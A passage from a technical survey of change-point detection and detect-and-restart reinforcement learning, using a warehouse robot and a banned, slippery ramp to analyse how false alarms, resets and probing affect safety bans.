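where δ is the largest acceptable probability of a false alarm. For δ = 0.01 the threshold is 36.9 after 10,000 readings. By their theorem, the alarm then comes within 141 readings of the change with a probability of at least 99%. Because the evidence depends on the square of x̄, a ramp that has become more slippery sets off the alarm just as readily as one that has become safer. A gate that uses this test must also check the sign.

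The generalised Shiryaev–Roberts test starts with the same evidence for each possible starting point as the GLR test. It raises e to the power of each value, adds the results and takes the logarithm of the sum. This gives more weight to a change whose exact time is unclear. If ten neighbouring starting points each have 5 nats of evidence, the GLR statistic is 5 and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is 7.3. The threshold is also higher by log n, so the larger statistic does not by itself mean faster detection.

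When the old mean is also unknown, the detector splits the record at each possible change time, averages the readings on each side, and measures how far the two averages lie from the overall average. If 100 readings that average 0 come before 20 that average 1, the evidence is 8.3 nats, compared with 10 when the detector knows the old mean. The guarantee also becomes much weaker. With 9,000 readings before the change and the same 1% error levels, the proven limit on the delay is 638 readings. Huang and Veeravalli simulated this shift, from a mean of 0 to a mean of 1, and found delays well below the limit, so the limit is high in large part because the proof is loose.

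Neither generalised test has a recursion like CUSUM's, so each new reading means going back over every possible starting point. In their simulations, Huang and Veeravalli had the GLR test consider only about the last 700. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, find that skipping some starting points preserves the limit on false alarms and may lengthen the delay slightly. Their own GLR test is for rewards between 0 and 1. They consider its proven threshold too cautious in practice and recommend log(n^(3/2)/δ) instead, which gives 18.4 after 10,000 readings with δ = 0.01. On the grip sensor, that threshold would cut the GLR test's typical delay from about 74 readings to 37, but the operator would lose the proof that false alarms stay below 1%.

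### Keeping a probability instead of a score

A Bayesian detector starts from an assumption about how often changes happen. Let ρ be the probability that the change comes at any given reading, and p the current probability that it has already come. Albert Shiryaev's version, from the 1960s, updates p in two steps. It first allows for a change at the new reading, which raises p to p̃ = p + (1 − p)ρ. Then it applies Bayes' rule, with L for the reading's likelihood ratio:

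new p = p̃L / (p̃L + 1 − p̃)

The detector raises an alarm when p passes a limit such as 0.99. Suppose ρ is 0.001, p starts at 0, and every reading from the new surface is exactly 1. Then p passes 0.5 after 12 readings and 0.99 after 22. If ρ is 0.00001 instead, it passes 0.99 after 31. An operator who has no idea how often crews resurface ramps has to guess ρ.

Shiryaev's detector looks for a single change between two known distributions, while Bayesian online change-point detection can handle repeated changes between unknown distributions. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, meaning the number of readings since the last change. For each run length, it calculates how probable a new reading is given only the readings in that run, then multiplies the run length's probability by the result. It moves a small share of each product, equal to the assumed probability of a change,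 to a run length of zero, and moves the rest up by one. Finally, it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After a change, the long runs predict new readings poorly, so probability shifts to the short ones.

The useful number for a gate is the total probability of all runs that began after the ban. The method also works when the environment changes several times, such as when ice melts and returns. In *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023) trace the standard method to Fearnhead and Liu (2007) and adapt a simplified version for a learning agent.

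### What each guarantee promises

A detector with a mean time to a false alarm of 10,000 readings will often raise one sooner. With a high threshold, the time to a false alarm has a nearly exponential distribution, as Xie and colleagues note, so a mean of 10,000 readings gives about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 readings and about a 63% chance in the first 10,000. The table shows the results for CUSUM on the grip sensor, assuming the mean time equals its guaranteed minimum. The fourth column also assumes one real resurfacing per million readings, or about one every two years, and a detector that restarts after every false alarm.

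| Threshold b | Mean time to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Share of alarms that are real | Delay in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 7 days | almost 100% | 1% | 18 |
| 13.8 | 1.9 years | 41% | 50% | 28 |
| 18.4 | 190 years | 0.5% | 99% | 37 |

The fourth column matters most for a gate, because a crossing is worth trying only when the probability there exceeds about 0.955. An alarm at b = 9.2 falls far short of that even though the detector is working as designed, because real changes are so rare that false alarms outnumber them by 100 to 1. To reach 0.955, the operator needs a threshold of about 16.9, which means a delay of 34 readings. Shiryaev's detector gives this probability directly, but its accuracy depends on the assumed ρ. CUSUM runs without a value for ρ, but the operator still has to assume one to calculate the probability.

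A third kind of guarantee limits the probability of any false alarm over a whole period. CUSUM with a fixed threshold can't give this guarantee over an unlimited period, because the probability of a false alarm tends to 1 (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025, *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*). Tajer's paper contains a proof that the same is true of any detector whose average delay is at most some number r, whenever the change comes. Such a detector must raise an alarm within about 2r readings of any change at least half the time. Readings from an unchanged surface can look like changed ones by chance, so every block of 2r readings carries at least some fixed probability of a false alarm, and over enough blocks a false alarm is bound to happen.

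A detector can keep the probability of a false alarm below a fixed limit indefinitely only if its delay grows. Huang and Veeravalli raise CUSUM's threshold with the logarithm of time, which keeps that probability below δ. With δ = 0.01 and one of the settings they allow, the threshold is 17.1 after a week of readings and 21.5 after a year, so the delay grows from 34 minutes to 43. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires the same kind of guarantee from any detector built into its learning agents: a limit on false alarms over the whole run and a delay that grows only logarithmically. This guarantee also suits a gate, because the operator can set δ for the lifetime of the ramp.

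### Tuning for reward and tuning for harm

Researchers usually choose δ to help an agent earn more reward. A false alarm makes a typical bandit algorithm discard good estimates and explore again, while a late alarm leaves it acting on bad estimates for too long. Both errors reduce reward, so the designer looks for the balance that loses the least. Besson and colleagues prove a regret bound for A actions, T rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, in which false alarms contribute about AδT if nothing changes. They set δ to T^(−γ) with γ above ½ and at most 1, so for 10,000 rounds δ can be anywhere from 0.0001 to just under 0.01. A smaller δ would hardly improve the bound, because exploration and detection delay make up most of it. Huang and Veeravalli report that such analyses set the probabilities of a false alarm and a late alarm to the same level.

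Equal error levels for late and false alarms make little sense for the ramp. The robot loses 0.9 per trip when an alarm is late, but a false alarm could revive its old habit on the worn surface, where it would lose about 380 a day. Regret is an average over many possible runs, so a low regret bound does not rule out a serious accident in a single run.

It might seem enough to count the harm as a large negative reward and then balance the two errors as before. For the ramp this works surprisingly well. Let c be the cost of one reading's delay, C the cost of a false alarm and N the expected number of readings before the real change. The expected cost is then about

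c × b/D + C × N × e^(−b)

and it is lowest at b = log(CND/c). At 20 trips a day, a minute's delay costs 0.0125. If a false alarm cost only 1 and the change came after a million readings on average, the best threshold would be 17.5. At a cost of 380 it is 23.4, and the delay goes from 35 minutes to 47. If a fall could injure someone and the operator made the cost a thousand times higher still, that would add only another 14 minutes.

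Caution adds little delay here because the sensor's signal is clear. With a shift of 0.1, the same thousandfold increase would add 1,380 readings, or almost a day. Even that delay is minor compared with an injury, but it would matter if the safe period lasted only a few hours, as it might between two spells of ice. An operator who doesn't want to put a price on injuries can cap the probability of a false alarm over the ramp's lifetime and accept whatever delay results.

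These calculations all assume that readings from the worn surface keep following the distribution f₀. Under that assumption, a threshold of 23.4 puts false alarms at least 29,000 years apart on average. A real sensor would work loose or drift out of calibration long before then, and if its readings rose, CUSUM would add them up as evidence of a new surface.

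## Reinforcement learning that restarts when a change is detected

The operator could send the grip sensor's alarm to a person, who would then decide about the ramp. In most research on changing environments, the alarm instead goes straight to the learning algorithm, which discards some or all of what it has learned. This removes estimates that are now wrong, but it may also remove what the agent learned about danger.

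### Forgetting, scheduled restarts and detection

An agent in a changing environment must eventually stop relying on old data. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) distinguishes continual forgetting, scheduled restarts and restarts triggered by a detector.

With continual forgetting, the agent either keeps only a sliding window of recent data or gives each observation less weight as it ages. Either way, an algorithm that favours seldom-tried actions eventually sends the robot back up the worn ramp. If its data lose 0.1% of their weight per trip, then after about 2,300 trips, or 115 days, ten old crossings count as much as one new crossing. The designer also has to match the rate of forgetting to the rate of change, which is usually unknown.

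Scheduled restarts happen at times fixed in advance and erase what the learner has learned. Alami and colleagues compare their method with a schedule that restarts at step i³/K² for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where K is the number of changes the designer expects. If the designer expects one resurfacing in a year of 7,300 trips, the schedule restarts the robot's learning 18 times, at trips 8, 27, 64, 125 and so on. While the ramp is worn, each restart is likely to cause at least one more fall, because the robot has to learn about the ramp again.

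A detect-and-restart agent keeps all its data until a test signals a change, so the designer doesn't need to know how many changes to expect, when they will come or how large they will be. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, this approach can also achieve a better regret bound, which grows as √T over T episodes. The best earlier bounds for scheduled restarts grow as T^(2/3) if the designer knows the number of changes and as T^(3/4) otherwise. For 50,000 episodes, these three bounds come to about 220, 1,360 and 3,340, leaving out constants and other factors. The robot's record of its falls also stays intact until an alarm sounds, but the restart can then erase the whole record at once.

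### Probing episodes and a full reset

DARLING is a wrapper for an existing learner designed for a fixed environment, called the base learner. It divides experience into episodes of H steps and works as follows:

1. In an ordinary episode, the base learner chooses the actions and learns from the results.
2. At regular intervals there is a probing episode, in which the agent picks every action uniformly at random. The base learner never receives these data.
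3. For each combination of state, action and step, DARLING keeps a reward history and adds the rewards it observes there while probing.
4. For each such combination and each possible next state, it also keeps a transition history. It adds a 1 if the agent moved to that state and a 0 if it moved elsewhere, so a change in the transition probability becomes a change in the average of a string of ones and zeros.
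5. Whenever a history gets a new entry, DARLING runs a change detector on it. In the experiments this was a GLR test, but any detector will do if its delay grows only logarithmically as the required error rates shrink.
6. If any history sets off the detector, DARLING resets the base learner at the end of the episode and empties all the histories. It then probes a little more often than before.

The method probes at random because a good learner takes inferior actions less and less often, so it would rarely detect a change in one of them. On the worn ramp, probing means more falls. Withholding the probing data from the base learner keeps its performance guarantee valid between restarts.

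Suppose the warehouse has 10 locations, 4 possible actions and trips of 10 steps. DARLING then keeps 400 reward histories and 4,000 transition histories. Only 110 of these 4,400 concern the action of going up the ramp from its foot. The others concern aisles, doors and the lift, but an alarm in any one of them erases everything the base learner has learned, including about the ramp.

The large number of histories also makes false alarms more likely. If each detector has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the probability of a false restart before the next real change is at most 4,400δ in this warehouse. In the theory, δ = T^(−γ) with γ above 1. With γ = 1.1 and 50,000 episodes, the upper bound is about 3%.

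### The regret bound and its conditions

Gerogiannis and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for each episode. They prove that with a suitable base learner, DARLING's regret is at most of the order of

√(S × A × H³ × N × T)

for S states, A actions and N changes in T episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. To see where this comes from, start with the base learner. In a fixed environment, its regret after n episodes is of the order of √(SAH³n). The changes split the run into about N stretches of T/N episodes, and N × √(SAH³T/N) equals √(SAH³NT).

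Detection must not add more than this. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most H, and probing in a fraction α of the episodes loses at most αTH. Probing less often reduces this loss, but the wait for enough samples after each change grows as 1/α. The losses from probing and waiting balance when α is proportional to √(N/T), and then both grow as √(NT). DARLING isn't given N, so it uses its count of restarts instead.

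Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than √(SAH³NT) in every environment, apart from constants and logarithms. For each stretch between changes, they construct two nearly identical environments. In one, a particular choice is slightly better than all the others. In the other, the choice that the algorithm tries least is better still. An algorithm that has hardly tried this choice can't tell the environments apart, so it must do badly in at least one. A banned action is an extreme case, since the agent doesn't try it at all.

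The upper bound requires two conditions. An agent acting at random must have at least some probability p of being in any given state at any given step. Changes must also be far enough apart for the histories to fill up before each change and for the detector to respond after it. The histories can fill very slowly, since collecting n samples for one combination of state, action and step takes about nA/(pα) episodes. With p = 0.05, 4 actions and one probing episode in 100, collecting 20 samples takes 160,000 episodes, or about 22 years at the robot's 20 trips a day.

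The two bounds also match less closely than they appear to. In the environments used to prove the lower bound, the agent always starts in the same waiting state and can't reach some other states in the first few steps, which violates the first condition. In the proof of the upper bound, the detection delay grows with A and 1/p, but the final formula omits this. The bounds still agree on how regret grows with the number of episodes and changes, which is the main advance over earlier methods.

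A second version of DARLING handles environments with infinitely many states, if d known features describe each state-action pair and the rewards and transitions depend linearly on those features. Its regret is on the order of d√(H³NT), which again matches a lower bound. This version can't monitor every state, so after each restart it first acts at random to find out which pairs it visits most. For 2 actions, 5 features, 10 steps and 50,000 episodes, the theorem's formula gives about 7,200 episodes of random actions after every alarm.

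### DARLING in experiments

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING in ten simulated environments, five of each type, for 50,000 episodes. They drew the times between changes at random, with averages of about 76, 660 and 5,700 episodes, and also tested gradual drift. DARLING earned the highest total reward in every scenario with abrupt changes and also did well under drift. It took 0.83 milliseconds per episode in the environments with finitely many states. The environments violated the theorem's conditions in almost every case, so the method seems to work well in settings the proof doesn't cover.

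It is less clear how much of this success comes from detection. The experiments used the theorem's formula for the probing rate, α = √(kSAH)/(2√T log²T), where k is one more than the number of restarts so far. In the example warehouse, this gives one probing episode in about 2,600, or 20 in the whole run if there are no restarts. Those 20 episodes would supply 200 samples for 400 reward histories, far too few to detect a change. DARLING also used a strong recent base learner, UCB-MQ, and total reward doesn't separate the learner's contribution from the detector's.

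The detector's settings were also less cautious than the theory requires. The experiments used the threshold that Besson and colleagues recommend without a proof, and set δ to 1/√T, or about 0.0045. With 4,400 histories, the limit on the probability of a false restart would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. These settings make sense when a false restart leads only to some relearning. None of the experiments included a forbidden action or counted harm separately from reward.

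### MASTER and its flaws

Before DARLING, MASTER had the best theoretical guarantee for detect-and-restart methods. Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo published it in 2021. MASTER runs copies of a base learner over stretches of different lengths and checks whether the results are worse than the learner's regret guarantee allows in a fixed environment. It doesn't test rewards and transitions directly.

Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that in environments with finitely many states, this test needs at least 1.442 × 10^19 episodes before it can trigger. Running that many episodes at DARLING's speed would take about 380 million years. For the simplest of their own experiments, the minimum is 7.7 × 10^20 episodes.

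The numbers are so large because MASTER allows a very wide margin. Its analysis multiplies the learner's guaranteed average regret by 6(log₂T + 1)log(T/δ), which is about 1,500 for 50,000 episodes and δ = 0.01. The agent's results can't fall short by more than the total reward available, so the average regret must become tiny before any shortfall can exceed the margin. In any realistic run, MASTER therefore never restarts because of a detected change, so it doesn't help a robot that has learned to avoid the ramp.

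They also report an error in the proof. MASTER schedules its copies with independent random draws at the beginning of each block of episodes, and a block ends early if a test raises an alarm. One lemma requires the probability that a copy starts at a particular time, given that the block is still running. Wei and Luo use the original probability of the draw. But the copies influence when alarms occur, so knowing that no alarm has ended the block changes the probability that a copy has started, and the draws are no longer independent.

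Gerogiannis and colleagues see no easy way to repair the proof. They also developed a competing method, and the conclusion could still be true despite the error in its proof. But the problem with the trigger doesn't depend on the lemma, and even if MASTER's regret bound is correct, it exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H.

### Detectors that wait for the agent to return

The restarted Bayesian method of Alami and colleagues has no probing episodes. It gives each pair of state and action its own detector, which monitors the states that follow. The detector predicts each next state with the probability

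(times this state has followed + 1) / (number of observations + number of states)

and, like the standard Bayesian method, weighs up such forecasts for every possible starting time since the last restart. When a forecast that started later outweighs the one that uses all the data since the last restart, the detector declares a change. The agent then sets its counts to zero for all pairs, not only for the one that raised the alarm.

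The base learner, UCRL2, is optimistic. It considers every environment compatible with its data, within confidence limits, and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. Alami and colleagues prove a regret bound that also grows as √T, with an additional term for detection delays. In simulations with randomly timed changes, their agent earned nearly as much reward as a version of UCRL2 that knew every change-point in advance.

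A pair's detector runs only when the agent visits that pair. If the robot avoids the ramp, the ramp's detector receives no data, and a resurfacing can go unnoticed indefinitely. The regret bound doesn't include this wait, because its delay term measures delay in observations, not the time until the agent tries the pair again. The detectors also monitor states but not rewards, so netting under the ramp would not trigger an alarm.

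The ban could still end by accident if the crew rearranges an aisle that the robot uses every day, because that aisle's detector will raise an alarm and erase the ramp's record as well. Alami and colleagues suggest that future versions could take into account whether a change is local or global before restarting.

### Switching to a stored policy

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, describe an agent that keeps what it has learned instead of starting again. For each set of conditions it has met, called a context, the agent stores a policy and a group of neural networks that predict the next state and reward. It also keeps a CUSUM score for each stored context, which compares that context's predictions with the current context's predictions.

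Another score measures the evidence for a context the agent has never met. It compares the current model with an imaginary one whose prediction is always wrong by a fixed number of standard deviations, m. If a measurement lies z standard deviations from the current model's prediction, the score changes by (z² − m²)/2. With m = 2, a measurement that is off by 4 standard deviations adds 6. The experiments used a threshold of 100, so 17 such measurements in a row would raise an alarm.

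By the usual formula, a threshold of 100 allows about one false alarm in 10^43 steps, but only if the agent's models are exactly right. The agent learns them from data, so Alegre and colleagues let it gather experience in each new context before the test begins.

If a stored context has the highest score after an alarm, the agent immediately switches to that context's policy. If a new context scores highest, the agent creates a new model, an empty dataset and a new policy, which starts as a copy of the previous one.

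Alegre and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot that had to cope with wind, faulty joints and new target speeds. The agent's reward dropped at first when it met a new context, but was nearly optimal when a familiar one returned. After training, it performed almost as well as a version that recognised every context instantly, even when the context changed every 25 steps. The agent treated the wind as part of the default context because the wind hardly affected the robot's movements. This reduced its reward only slightly, but it shows that an agent can use the same policy in two situations that look alike in its data, even if one is more dangerous.

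In the ramp example, both results of an alarm carry a risk. A copied policy still avoids the ramp, but its new dataset contains no falls. If the robot keeps training on that data, it may forget the danger, as the agents in Lipton and colleagues' experiments did.

Switching to a stored policy can bring back the old behaviour without relearning. Suppose the robot used the ramp all summer while the ramp's surface was good. In autumn the surface wore out and the warehouse floors became damp, so the robot stored a second context in which it takes the long way. Next summer the floors dry out, and the data the robot collects on the long way match the first context again. It loads the summer policy and crosses the ramp on every trip, although nobody has repaired the surface.

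### Alarms that change how the agent explores

*A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes Behavior-Aware Detection and Adaptation (BADA), which looks for changes in the agent's behaviour and neither resets the learner nor switches policies. BADA converts the states, actions and rewards from each round of training into points in an abstract space. It then measures how far the points have moved since the previous round using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. To judge whether this distance is unusual, it shuffles the points between the two rounds many times and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large. If that rarely happens, BADA declares a change. At a 5% significance level, the test would give a false alarm in about one in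 20 unchanged rounds.

After an alarm, BADA rewards the agent for behaving differently from before, and the larger the detected change, the larger the reward. In experiments with the shooting game Doom, BADA adapted faster than an agent that restarted from scratch. Its detection score (F1, which combines missed changes and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 across four scenarios. In one scenario, the score fell from 0.89 with two changes to 0.56 with nine. For a robot that always takes the long way, behaving differently means taking the ramp, so BADA would reward the forbidden action even if the change had nothing to do with the ramp.

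*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) presents MORPHIN, which monitors the total reward per episode with the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM that adds up deviations from the running average. An alarm resets the agent's exploration rate to its maximum, so the agent chooses actions at random at first and then gradually less often. The agent keeps its table of estimated values and changes an estimate faster when an outcome differs more from it. In a grid where the goal moved every 300 episodes, MORPHIN needed 23,292 steps in total, compared with 40,684 for ordinary Q-learning.

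In a traffic simulation, MORPHIN detected an increase in congestion but missed a later decrease, because the new rewards lay within the range it had already seen. A gate for a forbidden action has to detect this kind of improvement. The robot's reward on the long way is the same before and after the ramp is resurfaced, so a test on total reward would have nothing to detect.

### What an alarm does to the ban

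A full reset deletes the robot's estimate of −19 along with everything else it has learned. The number of falls it then needs to relearn the lesson depends mainly on how it explores. The table shows what would happen after a false alarm, when the ramp is still worn.

| Response to the alarm | Crossings before the robot avoids the ramp again | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset, robot compares average rewards | 5 | 1 |
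| Full reset, robot uses UCRL2 | more than 1,100 | about 230 |
| Exploration back to its maximum, estimates kept | 50 | 10 |
| Switch to a stored policy that uses the ramp | about 113 | 23 |
| External block stays in place | 0 | 0 |

The first robot crosses the ramp until it falls, which takes five crossings on average. That one fall lowers its average for the ramp far below its average for the long way.

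UCRL2 needs so many crossings because it assumes that little-tried actions are as good as the data plausibly allow. This optimism helps keep regret low when mistakes are tolerable. On a scale from 0 for a fall to 1 for a good crossing, the long way scores 0.99 and the worn ramp averages 0.8. After n crossings, the upper confidence limit is √(7 log(4t/δ)/(2n)) above the ramp's average, where t is the total number of trips. With δ = 0.01, that limit stays at or above the maximum score of 1 until n is about 1,140. Until then, the robot treats the ramp as possibly the best route, and if it breaks ties at random, it keeps crossing. UCB-MQ, the base learner in DARLING's experiments, is also optimistic, though its numbers would differ.

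The third row assumes that exploration starts at 100% and falls by 1% per trip, and that half of the random choices lead to the ramp. The stored estimate of −19 still guides the non-random choices, so most of the falls come early. In the fourth row, the robot needs evidence that it has switched to the wrong context. If both stored models have the right fall probabilities and only the crossings distinguish the contexts, each crossing provides 0.88 nats of evidence on average. The high threshold of 100 makes false alarms rare, but it means that correcting this mistake takes 113 crossings, or nearly six days.

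A penalty in the reward survives a reset because it is part of the training signal, not something the robot has learned. But it can't prevent the first crossings after the reset, since the robot has to cross the ramp and receive the penalty before it learns to avoid the ramp again.

An external block still prevents forbidden actions after the learner is reset, provided its designers store its rules separately. The table of catastrophic actions that Shperberg and colleagues propose would continue to stop a robot that had forgotten every fall. The robot may try the ramp more often after a reset, but the block stops each attempt.

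The block also prevents probing, since DARLING's random actions would never get the robot onto the ramp and its histories for crossings would stay empty. If a human overseer also penalised each blocked attempt, as in Abel and colleagues' scheme, the ramp's reward history would contain only that penalty, which is the same on both surfaces.

The greatest danger arises when one alarm both resets the learner and lifts the block. Before the alarm, the block and the robot's own avoidance both keep it off the ramp. If only the block is lifted by mistake, the robot still takes the long way at first, because its estimate for the ramp is −19. If the alarm also erases that estimate, a robot with an optimistic learner will soon take the ramp.

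Resetting only the estimates that the change affects would avoid some of this. DARLING identifies which history set off the alarm, so it could in principle keep its data on the ramp when the change is in the lift. But the effects of a change can spread, because the value of an action depends on everything that may follow it, and a full reset avoids working out which values are still correct. The record of falls on the ramp is simpler, because it describes what happened there and doesn't depend on the lift. An operator can keep that record and the block outside the part of the system that an alarm resets. A new lift then makes the robot relearn its routes, but the ramp stays closed until there is evidence about the ramp.

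## Detecting a change in an action the agent never takes

Evidence about the ramp is hard to get while the robot stays off it. The grip sensor avoided this problem by taking readings on the ramp whether or not anything crossed. Without such a source, no detector can pick up the crew's visit.

### Two warehouses with the same data

Imagine two warehouses that are identical except that a crew resurfaces the ramp in one of them on the night of day 100. Identical robots work in the two warehouses and always take the long way.

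The robot's record is the sequence of its actions and observations. The probability of any particular record is a product with two factors for each step:

P(action | record so far) × P(observation | record so far, action)

The first factor is the robot's policy, which is the same in both warehouses. The second factor depends on the warehouse, but the two warehouses differ only in what follows a crossing, and the record contains no crossings. Each factor is therefore the same in both warehouses, so every record is equally probable in both. An alarm depends only on the record and any random numbers the detector generates, so an alarm by any given date is also equally likely in both.

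So if a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm within a year on the worn ramp, it also has a 1% chance of detecting the new surface within that year. Lowering the threshold raises both chances equally. A better statistic or a longer record doesn't help, because any record without crossings, however long, is equally probable in both warehouses. The robot has to cross now and then, or somebody has to supply information from outside its record, or the designer has to assume that a change to the ramp also changes something the robot does observe.

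A few crossings help only a little. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) contains a quantitative version of the argument. The divergence between the agent's data in a changed and an unchanged world equals the divergence for a single use of the changed action, multiplied by the expected number of uses, so it is zero if the agent never uses the action. On the resurfaced ramp, each crossing supplies 0.217 nats of evidence on average. Any test that catches the resurfacing 95% of the time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm, needs at least 4.18 nats, and therefore at least 19 crossings on average after the change.

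### What the probes cost

A probe is an action taken for evidence rather than reward, in this case a crossing. If the operator runs CUSUM on the results, each crossing without a fall adds log(0.999/0.8), or 0.22, to the score, and each fall subtracts 5.3. After the resurfacing, the score takes about 43 crossings to reach the detection threshold of 9.2.

Those 43 crossings cause almost no falls, because the ramp is safe by then. But before that, nobody knows when the crew will come, so the robot has to keep testing the ramp while it is still worn. At one crossing a day, it would fall about 73 times in a year.

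| Probing schedule | Falls per year on the worn ramp | Time to detect a resurfacing |
|---|---|---|
| Every trip | 1,460 | 2 days |
| Once a day | 73 | 6 weeks |
| Once a week | 10 | 10 months |
| Once a month | 2.4 | 3.6 years |

Halving the falls doubles the delay. To find the cheapest schedule, let r be the number of crossings per day. Probing costs 19r a day while the ramp is worn, and each day of delay afterwards forgoes 18, which is 20 trips at 0.9. If the crew comes after two years, the total is

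730 × 19r + 18 × 43/r

and it is lowest when the robot crosses about once every four days. The total is then about 6,550, with 34 falls and a delay of six months. A robot that never probed would lose the same amount by taking the long way past a good ramp for a year. Probing therefore pays only if the new surface lasts longer than that.

A larger penalty for falling makes probing less useful. If the penalty were 500 instead of 100, the best schedule would be one crossing about every 13 days. Detection would then take about 18 months, and the robot would still fall about 11 times on average before the crew came. If a fall could injure someone and the penalty were 100,000, the robot would lose an average of 99 per crossing even on the resurfaced ramp, so there would be no reason to probe.

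The operator also has to keep the results of the probes away from the learner, because a lucky run could revive its old habit.

### Why bandit algorithms force exploration

Designers of bandit algorithms, like DARLING's designers, accept such drawbacks because a good learner rarely returns to an inferior action. In a fixed environment, the number of times it does so grows only logarithmically with time. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) calculates that, in a run of T rounds, a detector needs on the order of log T samples of an action, but the learner takes on the order of T rounds to try an inferior action that many times.

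Suppose a robot has crossed the ramp about 10 × log t times by trip t, and the crew resurfaces the ramp after trip 1,000. At that pace, the robot won't complete its next 43 crossings until about trip 74,000, ten years later.

The 2008 paper proves that efficiency makes this unavoidable. For any algorithm that still tries the inferior action at least a few times, there is a world where that action becomes the best for a while and where the algorithm's regret, multiplied by its regret in an unchanged world, is at least a constant times T. An algorithm with regret of order log T in the unchanged world therefore has regret of at least order T/log T in the other, and no algorithm can keep both below the order of √T. Besson and colleagues conclude that an agent should try every action, even a clearly worse one, about once every √(AT/N) rounds, where A is the number of actions and N is the number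 of changes. With two routes and one resurfacing in a year of 7,300 trips, that is one crossing every 121 trips, leaving out constants, or 60 crossings and 12 falls a year.

Some algorithms probe less as time passes. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lengthens the gap between probing sessions in proportion to the square root of the time since the last alarm. With two routes and the tuning parameter set to 1, the robot would cross about 85 times in the first year, falling 17 times, and about 85 more times over the next three years. Any alarm, even a false one, resets the schedule to its initial, more frequent probing.

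In *Generalized non-stationary bandits*, Manegueu, Carpentier and Yu (2021) reduce the number of alarms instead. Their algorithm, PrudentBandits, also regularly retries rejected actions, but it tests only for changes large enough to make a rejected action the best one. If the ramp's fall probability went from 0.2 to 0.4, the algorithm would not need to restart. This suits a gate well, although the robot still has to make the crossings.

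### Detection Augmented Learning

Detection Augmented Learning (DAL), a framework by Gerogiannis and colleagues, shows how far an agent can cut the number of different actions it probes. Like DARLING, it adds probes and a change detector to a learner for fixed environments, here a bandit algorithm, and restarts after an alarm. But DAL probes on a schedule instead of at random. After each restart, the agent takes every action in a chosen list once, lets the bandit algorithm run for a much longer stretch, and then goes through the list again.

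The list is called a covering set. The designer chooses it so that any change large enough to matter alters the average result of at least one action on it. How short it can be depends on what the actions have in common:

- If rewards are a weighted sum of known features, one action for each independent combination of features is enough. In the experiments, 100 actions with ten features needed ten probes.
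- If taking one action also reveals the rewards of others, the set needs only enough actions to reveal them all. In one test, 12 actions formed a ring and each revealed its two neighbours' rewards, so four probes covered all 12.
- If the actions have nothing in common, the covering set contains every action.

The covering set includes the ramp because there is no structure to exploit, but the recommended probing rate is very low, as with DARLING. For two routes and a year of 7,300 trips, the formula in DAL's main theorem gives one crossing at the start and another after about 19,000 trips. Collecting 43 crossings at that rate would take over a century.

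The formula also gives very few probes in the experiments. With ten actions in the covering set and runs of 50,000 rounds, the agent would probe each action once after each restart and rarely a second time. DAL still had lower regret than its competitors in most tests. Gerogiannis and colleagues explain that when the number of actions was finite, they also fed the detector the results of the bandit algorithm's own choices. Nearly all the evidence must have come from those results. A robot that obeys a ban never chooses to cross the ramp, so this version of DAL would have almost no data on it.

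DAL can also learn which actions to probe more often. After trying every action in the covering set once, the agent uses the remaining probes in a block on the actions with the highest scores. An action's score is its evidence of change per observation, plus a bonus if that evidence still varies a lot. In tests that used only probe data, this cut the average detection delay from 1,624 rounds to 1,030 in runs of 50,000 rounds, and from 7,482 to 3,288 in runs of a million. Regret hardly changed in the shorter runs and fell by 13% in the longest.

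The rule does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. If the ramp becomes even more slippery, the crossings that reveal this also cause the robot to probe the ramp more often, so it makes more crossings as the danger grows.

### The most informative action

Statisticians call choosing what to observe next controlled sensing. A typical example is a security camera that can point at only one place at a time. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the goal is to detect a change quickly, whereas a bandit algorithm aims for low regret. Looking in the wrong place delays detection but does no other harm.

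Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, prove a limit on how fast any such detector can be. Let D_max be the largest divergence that any single action offers for the change in question, and α the permitted probability of a false alarm before time m. The expected delay is then at least

log(1/α) / (20 × D_max)

or m/2, whichever is smaller. The action that attains D_max is the most informative action, and the fastest way to detect a change is to take it every time. The agent doesn't know in advance which action that is, because it doesn't know what the change will be. Gopalan and colleagues' algorithm therefore picks at random in a small fraction of rounds, estimates the change from those results, and otherwise takes whichever action would be most informative if the estimate were right.

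*Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides, 2023) identifies several faults in this work. The upper and lower bounds on the delay differ by a factor of more than 160. The false-alarm condition covers only the time before m, so a detector that always raises an alarm just after m would satisfy it. The estimate uses data from the beginning, so a long period without a change can bias it. Their method uses only a window of recent data and explores much less often. When false alarms are very rare, its delay approaches log γ / D_max, where γ is the mean time to a false alarm, and no method can do better.

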